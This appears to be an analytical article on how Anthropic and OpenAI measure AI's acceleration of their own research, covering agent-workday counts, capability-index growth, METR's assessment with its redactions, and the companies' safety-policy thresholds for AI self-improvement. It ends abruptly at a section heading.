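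OpenAI also publishes how long its agents work. It defines an agent-workday as eight hours of continuous work by an agent. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August. Infobae reports that by October they completed 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May.

The two figures appear to use different denominators, with August's 3.1 agent-workdays counted per human workday and the later 5.7 per calendar day. If researchers work five days a week and their agents run all week, 5.7 per calendar day is 5.7 × 7/5 ≈ 8 per human workday. Agent time would then have grown by a factor of about 2.6 since August, not the 1.8 that comes from dividing 5.7 by 3.1. An agent running day and night completes three eight-hour workdays every 24 hours, so 5.7 per calendar day is equivalent to just under two such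 agents per researcher.

Agent time is an input to research, although journalists sometimes treat it as an output. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its researchers work. An agent that takes eight hours to fix a bug adds eight times as much to OpenAI's figure as one that fixes the same bug in an hour, and time spent on failed approaches also counts. A model that did the same work twice as fast would halve the number of agent-workdays unless researchers found more for it to do.

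OpenAI's measures of input also grew at different rates. The median researcher's daily use of agents, priced at what outside customers would pay, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. This is an increase by a factor of almost 4, compared with 1.8 or 2.6 for agent time. Researchers may have moved to more expensive models, or agents may have produced more text per hour. Heavy users may also account for part of the gap, because the spending figure describes a median researcher while the August figure for agent time covers the whole organisation.

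Anthropic has published a number that can be converted into the same unit with some assumptions, but the result may not be comparable to OpenAI's figure. According to Mint, the most-used of Anthropic's internal platforms had about 30,000 agents busy with research and engineering at any given moment in August. If that held around the clock, it would come to 90,000 agent-workdays per calendar day. If 5,000 people used the platform, a number chosen only for illustration, each would have 18 agent-workdays, more than three times OpenAI's October figure. But Anthropic may count agents that are waiting for an experiment to finish, which OpenAI may not, and its platform serves engineers as well as researchers. It would be unclear how much of the gap came from these differences.

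### One work log, two methods

| | Anthropic's index | OpenAI's success rate | OpenAI's agent-workdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest figure | 26% | 46% (two to four hours), 35% (four to eight) | 5.7 |
| Numerator | Work that Claude leads | Tasks that agents complete on their own | Agent running time, in units of eight hours |
| Denominator | All AI R&D work measured | Tasks given to agents, apparently only those with a clear outcome | Human workdays in August; researchers and calendar days in October |
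| Weights | Not given by Mint or Business Today | Apparently one per task, within each length group | One per hour of running time |
| Rater | Anthropic's own models | An AI classifier | None, since this is a measure of time |
| Human help during the task | Allowed if AI still does most of the task | Counts against the agent | Makes no difference |

The denominator and the treatment of human help matter most when comparing the two measures. The denominator of Anthropic's index includes work that nobody gave to Claude, which lowers the index relative to OpenAI's success rate. The index also counts work that Claude led with some human correction, which raises it. Which effect is larger depends on how a laboratory uses its agents.

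Two hypothetical laboratories each log 200 research tasks in a week. Each task would take a person three hours and has a clear outcome. Researchers at the first laboratory delegate only the tasks they expect an agent to finish, while those at the second delegate almost everything and correct the agents as they go.

| | Cautious laboratory | Eager laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the log | 200 | 200 |
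| Given to agents | 60 | 160 |
| Agent finished without help | 40 | 32 |
| Agent did most of the task, with some correction | 8 | 96 |
| Agent failed and a person took over | 12 | 32 |
| **OpenAI's method: finished without help, out of tasks given to agents** | **67%** | **20%** |
| **Anthropic's method: led by AI, out of all tasks** | **24%** | **64%** |

The cautious laboratory's log produces a high figure under OpenAI's method and a low one under Anthropic's. The eager laboratory has the reverse. If the cautious laboratory published its success rate and the eager one published its automation index, the two would appear almost identical, at 67% and 64%, even though agents led more than twice as much of the work at the eager laboratory.

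Weighting tasks differently could widen the gap further. Suppose that in the cautious laboratory, each of the 48 tasks led by AI would take a person one hour, and each of the other 152 would take five. AI still leads 24% of the tasks, but these make up only 48 of 808 hours, or 6%. The laboratory would therefore look four times as automated if it counted tasks instead of hours.

OpenAI's researchers choose the tasks counted in its 46% figure and decide what to do with the results, so these tasks would not meet Anthropic's description of level 5 on Epoch's scale, even though the agents finish them on their own. The figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI is far ahead of Anthropic, where nothing measured has reached level 5. OpenAI's November measure is stricter than Anthropic's scale about human help during a task. It would exclude a task that an agent finishes after one correction, while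 the same task could easily be level 4 at Anthropic.

### Each series as a trend

Business Today reports that Anthropic thinks other laboratories could regularly publish comparable measurements so that people could track changes over time. The Tribune's *Anthropic flags AI systems' 'self-improvement'* quotes the company's aim of narrowing the gap between what AI companies and the public know about the pace of development. Even if levels can't be compared between companies, a repeated measurement at one company could help with this, for the same reason that repeated surveys can.

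Small rating errors are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The rise probably reflects a real change in how Anthropic's staff work, though its exact size depends on the raters' threshold. The trend would be more convincing if Anthropic used one fixed version of the rating model for every month. A newer Claude might rate the same records differently, so changing the rater midway could create or hide a rise. Anthropic could test this with little effort by having the new model re-rate some of February's records.

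OpenAI has some evidence of change that doesn't depend on an AI classifier. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Several teams that held office hours for failing experiments report lower attendance, and one has stopped holding them. These declines fit the high success rate for technical questions. They are also evidence that agents replaced some work people used to do, which can't be established from an automation share or a count of agent hours.

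The speeds of the two companies' trends are not comparable, though. Anthropic's share rose more than 26-fold, mainly because the February share was close to zero, while OpenAI's success rate for tasks of two to four hours only doubled. In percentage points, the rises are similar, at more than 25 for Anthropic and 23 for OpenAI, but a point on one measure has no fixed equivalent on the other. The same difficulty arises within OpenAI's own data, where success rates for longer tasks rose faster than those for shorter ones as a ratio (2.7 times compared with 2) but slightly more slowly in points (22 compared with 23).

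Chance could also explain some of the movement in OpenAI's September chart of success rates, which the company describes as generally rising from January to July. OpenAI dropped points based on fewer than 50 sessions, but a point based on 50 is still imprecise. If the true success rate is 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and two such points could differ by 18 percentage points by chance. Most points may be based on far more sessions, and OpenAI could settle this by publishing the counts.

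The November figures are stronger evidence of a rise, since success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. They don't show that the rise was steady, because most of it could have come after July, when the earlier chart ends, and GPT-6 Astra appeared only in September. The November measure also treats human help differently, and a change in the mix of tasks could account for part of the rise.

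Agents could contribute much more to research even if their success rate stayed flat. If researchers gave agents 1,000 tasks in January and 5,000 in July, and agents completed 40% each time, the number of completed tasks would rise from 400 to 2,000. The success rate measures how reliable agents are, not how much they do. But a rise in completed tasks would not show that research had accelerated, because the additional 1,600 might matter far less than the first 400.

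## Rates of progress on capability indices: Anthropic and OpenAI

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should improve faster than they used to. One way to check is to measure how fast a developer's best score grows on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The best-known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic and OpenAI each compute their own version, and Anthropic's is called AECI. METR used AECI in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic and found growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

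### How models and benchmarks share one scale

A simple average of benchmark scores can't track progress for long. Current models get almost everything right on the tests that models took in 2023, and few people run old models on the hardest new tests. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using this basic formula:

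expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* = 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 scores 50%, and models at 150, 160, 170 and 180 score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Successive 10-point gains in capability therefore add 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points to the benchmark score. Progress would appear to slow if measured by an average of raw scores, but it is steady on the index.

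Models that took different tests can share a scale if another model took both tests. Suppose the model at 150 also takes a harder benchmark with the same *a* and scores 27%. The formula then puts the harder benchmark's difficulty at 160. A later model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark has a capability of 160, even if it never took the easier one.

The size of a point is a convention. If someone doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every *a*, the formula would predict the same scores. Epoch therefore sets the scale by giving fixed scores to two reference models. A point on another company's index may be larger or smaller, so growth in points a year isn't necessarily comparable between indices. METR's 1.9 has the advantage of being a ratio of two growth rates on the same index, so the unit cancels.

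The ratio still depends on the shape of the curve. A benchmark score is roughly the share of tasks that are easy enough for the model, so the curve reflects how task difficulty is distributed. The formula above assumes that most tasks are near the middle of the difficulty range and fewer are at the extremes. A different assumption could stretch or compress the upper part of the scale, where the newest models are, relative to the lower part. If earlier growth stayed the same, stretching recent growth by half would raise a ratio of 1.9 to 2.85, and compressing it by 40% would lower the ratio to 1.14.

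### What private tests and unreleased models add

A developer that computes its own index can include internal benchmarks. These can be harder than public ones, so they can still measure improvement in the best models, and closer to the work the company cares about. A company might give more weight than Epoch does to coding and to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. If it also trains its models mainly for such tasks, its own index will rise faster than a broader one. Outsiders can't measure how much faster because they can't run the private tests on other companies' models.

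Including unreleased models brings the index up to date and removes the effect of release delays. Suppose two models are 10 points apart and staff get access to them six months apart, a rate of 20 points a year. If the company releases the first model at once but holds the second back for three months, the rate calculated from release dates is only about 13 points a year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR avoided this problem by using the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees.

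METR's data included an unreleased model from 2022 and three recent unreleased models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that the training runs for the three recent models finished in July, August to September, and September to October. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results for them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

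The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), algorithmic efficiency, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

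The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the estimated rate, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. Based on all the evidence METR had seen, most of its staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

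METR had not expected this result. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary, includes METR's reason for thinking a clear acceleration would be surprising. Improvements tend to get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on growing computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to speed up overall progress. thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's expectations are therefore unlikely to have produced the estimate, although the team still disagreed about it after seeing the evidence.

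### Which choices move the 1.9

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and the assumed spread of task difficulty. When METR varied its assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

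Anthropic's own estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because METR added data from newer models that Anthropic had not released. Those models kept improving quickly after Claude Mythos, which points to a lasting change in the rate of progress rather than a single jump. thezvi notes that the public models alone could also fit one large step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

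The data may reflect both a jump and faster growth. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fit the data quite well. METR's trend since October 2025 is 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before then. Growth at 1.63 times that rate would add about 25 points a year, and a jump of 4 points would make up the difference. The two accounts fit the past year almost equally well but imply different rates for the next one.

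The new models may also add less information than the same number of independent data points would. Two of the internal data points share dates with public models, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. If dprkay is right, a chance overestimate of one such model would probably affect both of its scores, so counting them as independent would make the trend look more certain than it is.

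METR compares growth before and after October 2025, and the ratio between the two rates depends on that date. Suppose the rate doubled in January 2026, from 15 to 30 points a year. Average growth from October 2025 to October 2026 would then be about 26 points, and the ratio would be 1.75 instead of 2. Putting the break too late would also lower the ratio, because some of the fast months would count as part of the slow period. But picking the date with the sharpest bend in noisy scores would tend to make the ratio too high. Reporting the ratio for several nearby dates would show how much the choice matters.

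Slow growth before the break raises the ratio just as much as fast growth after it. If Anthropic's normal rate were 20 points a year and the earlier rate of 15 were a temporary slowdown, the current 29 would be 1.45 times the normal rate. METR lists unusually slow growth from 2023 to 2025 as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration.

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers, which gives some support to this concern. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

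AECI consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Much of research can't be graded this way, since there is no answer key for choosing a promising question. If half of the work that matters is easy to check and improves 1.9 times as fast as before, while the other half improves at its old rate, overall progress is 1.45 times as fast.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the need for mechanical grading biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. He cites OpenAI's data on real research work, where the length of task that agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results predicted. This supports caution about benchmarks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so a change in their choices could hide some of the improvement. Naam makes little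 use of Anthropic data because the company hasn't published equally detailed figures. METR notes that AECI may also understate progress, since it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card, without them | 1.7 times |
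| dprkay's fit, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's range under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

All these figures are above 1, so some acceleration is likely. The evidence for a doubling is weaker because it depends on including the newest models and on Anthropic's earlier rate being typical.

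### OpenAI's 16.4 points a year

OpenAI reports that its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index. Epoch's figure for the best models from any developer is 14 points a year since September 2024. The ratio of the two is 16.4/14 ≈ 1.17. This is much smaller than Anthropic's 1.9, but the difference doesn't show that Anthropic sped up more.

The ratio of 1.17 divides one company's growth on one index by the whole industry's growth on another. If OpenAI's benchmarks differ from Epoch's, a point on one index may not be equivalent to a point on the other. METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic with itself on a single index.

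Epoch's baseline also overlaps with the period OpenAI is measuring, because roughly half of the time since September 2024 falls after August 2025. If OpenAI had the best model throughout and both indices used the same unit, an average of 14 points a year over two years, with 16.4 in the second year, would imply 11.6 in the first. OpenAI's acceleration would then be 16.4/11.6 ≈ 1.41.

The largest problem is that OpenAI may already have sped up before the baseline begins. The blogger nostalgebraist, responding to METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that growth in the industry's best ECI scores roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. Developers introduced reasoning models at that time, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Growth in Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

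If growth before the 2024 change was about half of Epoch's 14 points, OpenAI's 16.4 is about 2.3 times the older rate. The choice of baseline alone can therefore put OpenAI's acceleration well below Anthropic's or somewhat above it:

| Comparison | Current rate | Baseline rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with its own growth before October 2025, on AECI | 29 points a year | About 15 | 1.9 |
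| OpenAI with the industry since September 2024 | 16.4 points a year | 14 | 1.17 |
| OpenAI with the industry before the 2024 change | 16.4 points a year | About 7 | About 2.3 |

The two companies' current rates, 29 and 16.4 points a year, aren't directly comparable either, because each comes from the company's own index. On Epoch's public index, nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's models are now improving faster than OpenAI's, but by less than those figures suggest. Anthropic was slightly faster before each company's change and remains slightly faster after both. This comparison is fairer because it uses one index and each company's own history, but nostalgebraist acknowledges that the data is sparse and noisy because there are few public models.

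A better test would evaluate both companies' models on the same benchmarks, include unreleased models from both, and date each model by when staff could first use it. It would report each company's rate for the same periods, so that readers could choose the baseline.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was also growing quickly in the earlier period, so it would have sped up progress only if it had started growing faster. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds 5 points to the index. A company that doubles its compute every six months gains 10 points every year from compute. Its newest models use far more compute than its old ones, but the yearly gain stays the same. To gain 20 points a year from compute, the company would need to double it every three months.

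Anthropic gave METR its training compute figures for each domain, including pretraining and reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good results). METR could therefore look for such a change directly. Outsiders cannot repeat the check without the same confidential figures. The check also does not rule out other explanations, including more staff, better data, more computing power for experiments and better ways of using the same training compute.

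METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old rate, and progress without it would be 1.2 times the old rate. Both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If progress is 1.3 times the old rate and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI added only 0.18 times the old rate. If progress is 3 times the old rate and AI caused 90% of the increase, AI added 1.8 times the old rate, or ten times as much.

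The 80% also doesn't measure the full effect of AI on Anthropic's research. Staff already used AI before October 2025, so the earlier rate includes some help from AI. A comparison with no AI at all might show a larger effect.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became more important during 2026.

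nostalgebraist suggests a cause that doesn't depend on AI assistance. OpenAI's growth roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it, and the usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's later doubling could be the same improvement arriving a year late. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can move compute from one kind of training to another, or use it better, without its total growing faster.

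This argument is a good reason not to infer the cause from the timing alone. If coding agents had doubled Anthropic's progress, one might also expect a second acceleration at OpenAI, whose researchers use agents heavily. OpenAI's growth of 16.4 points a year doesn't obviously show one. But if improvements are becoming harder to find, as METR argues, OpenAI's growth might have slowed without AI, and agents could be contributing a lot even though the trend is straight. Anthropic's growth from reinforcement learning might likewise have faded in 2026 without AI's contribution.

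METR had internal estimates of algorithmic progress and records of which staff had contributed to it, so it was in a better position than outside readers to judge between these explanations. Its 80% estimate deserves more weight than a guess based on the public graph, but is still subjective. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Most of the effect METR describes comes from people working faster with AI's help.

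### What Anthropic redacted

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that the report had been redacted, and identify the findings that depended on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny lists some of the missing material, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

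The redactions affect METR's conclusions to different degrees. The 1.9 figure is the easiest to examine, because METR published the graph of AECI scores, which allowed dprkay to try other trend lines. Readers still have to trust the scores, since they can't run the private tests or use the unreleased models. The broader judgement of 1.3 to 3 and the 80% figure both draw partly on hidden evidence. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details readers would need to follow those changes.

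METR writes that the public must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, a possible conflict of interest, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question, so the change doesn't affect the 1.9, but it shows that Anthropic kept some control over what METR examined.

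In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding which research methods worked, but a less convincing one for hiding total growth in training compute or the share of progress that Anthropic's analysts attribute to AI, since competitors would learn little from an approximate figure for either. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

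The hidden evidence matters for policy as well as science. In its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

### Can the indices still measure the newest models?

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, an update on public models by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The title summarises their conclusion, and its two halves are connected because a model that improves quickly soon reaches the top of the available tests.

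The formula for the index shows why this is a problem. If the earlier benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and *a* = 0.1 has 100 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 5 percentage points, which corresponds to 2 points of capability. At 98% the standard error is only 1.4 percentage points, but the curve is so flat there that this corresponds to about 7 points of capability, or three months of progress on Anthropic's current trend.

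Faulty tasks make this worse. If 2 of the 100 tasks have wrong answers in the key, a perfect model scores 98%. The index would place it at about 180, along with every other model that solves all the valid tasks, even if some are much better than others. Combining many benchmarks reduces chance errors, but it doesn't help much if the newest models score near the maximum on most of them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted increasing saturation in Anthropic's benchmarks too.

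Saturation could lead METR to underestimate recent growth, because the tests can no longer measure all the improvement. It also makes the result depend more on the few hard benchmarks that remain. If a company has trained its latest model for those tasks, the index will rise more than the model's general ability does. The 1.9 figure depends heavily on the newest models, which are the hardest to place on the scale.

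New, harder tests would restore some precision, but developers would also need to run them on older models. Otherwise little would connect the new tests to the earlier part of the scale, and the comparison depends on the growth rate before October 2025. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models, so their results can't confirm Anthropic's scores for Models 2, 3 and 4. An outside evaluator could do that by running one set of unsaturated tests on those models and their public predecessors.

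## Thresholds for AI-accelerated research in three companies' policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy with a threshold for AI-accelerated research. If AI speeds up a company's progress enough to meet its threshold, the company is supposed to strengthen its security and other safeguards. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold, after three months in which the company, METR and outside commentators had interpreted much the same evidence differently. METR estimated the acceleration at a factor of 1.9, and Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2, so whether the threshold has been met can depend on how a doubling is defined.

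### What the three thresholds measure

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July 2026 gives two ways to reach the threshold, which Zinner (2026) sets out in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that the company makes "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate.

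Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress it has observed without significant AI contributions to research, and with the pace it would expect without such contributions. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration. Either an observed or an expected doubling can meet the threshold.

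The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. A model reaches it either by being an agent equivalent to a superhuman research scientist or by causing a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May of that year as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

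The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google does not quantify "substantially" or give dates for the historical rates. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. FutureSearch estimated a chance of about 30% that Google DeepMind would report crossing one by late 2027.

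| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Must AI be the cause? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pace of progress | Rate of improvement in AI capabilities, doubled | Fastest extended progress without significant AI help, and the pace expected without it | Plausibly, for a substantial part | Two years' progress in one year, observed or expected |
| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher, equal to an added engineer | The same researchers in 2024 | Yes | None given |
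| OpenAI, Critical (second sign) | Time for a generational improvement, cut to a fifth | 2024 | Yes | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate of AI progress, "substantially" faster | Historical rates, no dates | Yes | None given |

OpenAI's High level is defined by researcher uplift, while the thresholds in the other three rows are defined by acceleration. Kwa's estimate of a researcher uplift above 2 at Anthropic would therefore be relevant to a threshold like OpenAI's High, but it can't show that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

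OpenAI has its own evidence on the High level, from a poll of 28 researchers that used nearly the same comparison as the framework. Of the 28, 27 preferred the newest model to an engineer plus a 2024 model, in effect judging that the newest model had reached High, at least for their own work.

### How Anthropic's baseline changed

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold several times. In March 2025 it separated the ability to automate entry-level research from the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration. A model would meet the second threshold if it could cause the effective training compute of the world's most capable model to grow as much in one year as it would in two years at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Effective training compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that it had grown by roughly 35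 times a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or about 1,000 times in one year.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first.

The July version replaced the average with the fastest extended stretch. If that stretch was 1.3 times as fast as the average, the threshold rises from 2 to 2.6 times the average. The change makes sense because, with an average that includes slow years, a return to an earlier peak would count as acceleration. But it also made the threshold harder to reach just as the company was approaching it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among the changes since the previous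 report.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that a company whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic's July revision is open to that suspicion. However, Anthropic declared the revised threshold met four months later, so if the purpose was to avoid crossing it, the revision didn't work for long.

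### One laboratory under all three policies

Suppose that for the past six months a laboratory has improved its models 2.2 times as fast as it did in 2024, and it expects this to continue. Its 2024 rate was its fastest before AI contributed much. AI caused 75% of the increase and extra staff caused the rest. People still choose the research questions, and no AI system could replace them.

The increase is 1.2 times the old rate, of which AI caused 0.9 and extra staff 0.3. With the extra staff but no AI, progress would be 1.3 times the old rate.

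| Threshold | Crossed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, compared with the fastest earlier rate | Yes | 2.2 is above 2, and AI caused a substantial part |
| Anthropic, compared with the pace expected today without AI | No | 2.2 / 1.3 ≈ 1.7 |
| OpenAI, High | Probably | The implied researcher uplift is about 2.6 |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | 2.2 is below 5, and people still direct the research |
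| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Probably | 2.2 times is "substantially" faster on an ordinary reading |

We need a further assumption to tell from the three numbers whether AI has reached OpenAI's High level. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which uses an exponent of 0.55, researcher uplift must be about 2.6 for AI to speed up research 1.7-fold. An assistant who adds as much as the researcher produces alone gives an uplift of only 2.

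In OpenAI's example for the Critical threshold, a generational improvement takes four weeks after the speedup, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The imaginary laboratory would need about nine weeks.

Anthropic's two baselines give opposite answers. The second is also ambiguous. "The pace expected without AI" could mean a projection from the company's history, or what today's staff and computing power would achieve if they had no AI. I read the table's second row in the latter sense, under which the requirement is surprisingly strict. If total acceleration is *A* and AI caused a fraction *q* of the increase, progress without AI is *q* + (1 − *q*)*A*, and the laboratory crosses the line when:

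*A* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*A*) ≥ 2

With *q* = 0.75, the laboratory needs a total acceleration of 3. With *q* = 0.5, no acceleration would be large enough, because the left side approaches 2 but never reaches it. The requirement that AI plausibly cause "a substantial part" of the doubling would then be nearly redundant, which suggests that Anthropic means something closer to a projection.

How long the acceleration lasts also matters. A laboratory that ran at four times its 2024 pace for two years would make eight years' worth of progress without showing OpenAI's second sign of Critical. One that ran at five times its 2024 pace for three months and then returned to that pace would show the sign, if three months count as "several". Over the full year it would make 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 years' worth of progress. That matches Anthropic's number, but the laboratory would probably fail the further condition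 that continuing the trend should bring more acceleration.

OpenAI's fivefold requirement also depends on which part of 2024 is the baseline, because the industry's best scores began rising roughly twice as fast during that year. Five times the earlier rate would be about 35 points a year on Epoch's index, and five times the later rate would be about 70. OpenAI reported 16.4 points a year on its own version of the index, well below both.

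### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Between August and November, Anthropic and METR's staff made at least seven statements about whether Anthropic had met its threshold. The statements cover different dates, and some are about a single model while others are about the company's whole trend.

| Statement | What it covers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Models as of 15 July | Acceleration below a factor of 2 |
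| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | That model | No sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI |
| Anthropic's share prospectus, 2 November | The near future | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR's review of the risk report, 5 November | Models as of 15 July | Plausible that they had crossed it |
| Ajeya Cotra of METR, 6 November | METR's evidence up to October | It looks already crossed |
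| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | That model | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| Amended prospectus, 10 November | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Met |

In August, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends.

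METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought that the public report understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that METR used the private version to calculate that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year brings about 23.6 months of baseline progress. "Less than a factor of 2" is accurate, but few readers would guess from it how close the figure was to 2. METR also said that most of the relevant researchers, both its own and Anthropic's, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

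The system card for Opus 5.5 didn't settle the matter either. thezvi recalls its estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. That doesn't rule out a speedup of 2 times, so the card's finding is better read as a failure to establish a doubling than as evidence against one.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarised the policy's threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the increase plausibly attributable to AI. She went further than METR's review, concluding from its public report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold. Cotra hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report, and she stressed that she wasn't speaking for METR.

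Her conclusion doesn't contradict the METR researchers who leaned the other way, because they were judging mid-July and her evidence ran to October. Two of the three unreleased models in METR's data finished training after 15 July. Her summary omits the pace expected without AI and the requirement that the trend lead to greater acceleration. METR's evidence supports that requirement reasonably well, since the team found no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months. The missing baseline is a bigger problem. If the baseline is today's company without AI, METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the increase gives a ratio of only 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

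### Anthropic's position

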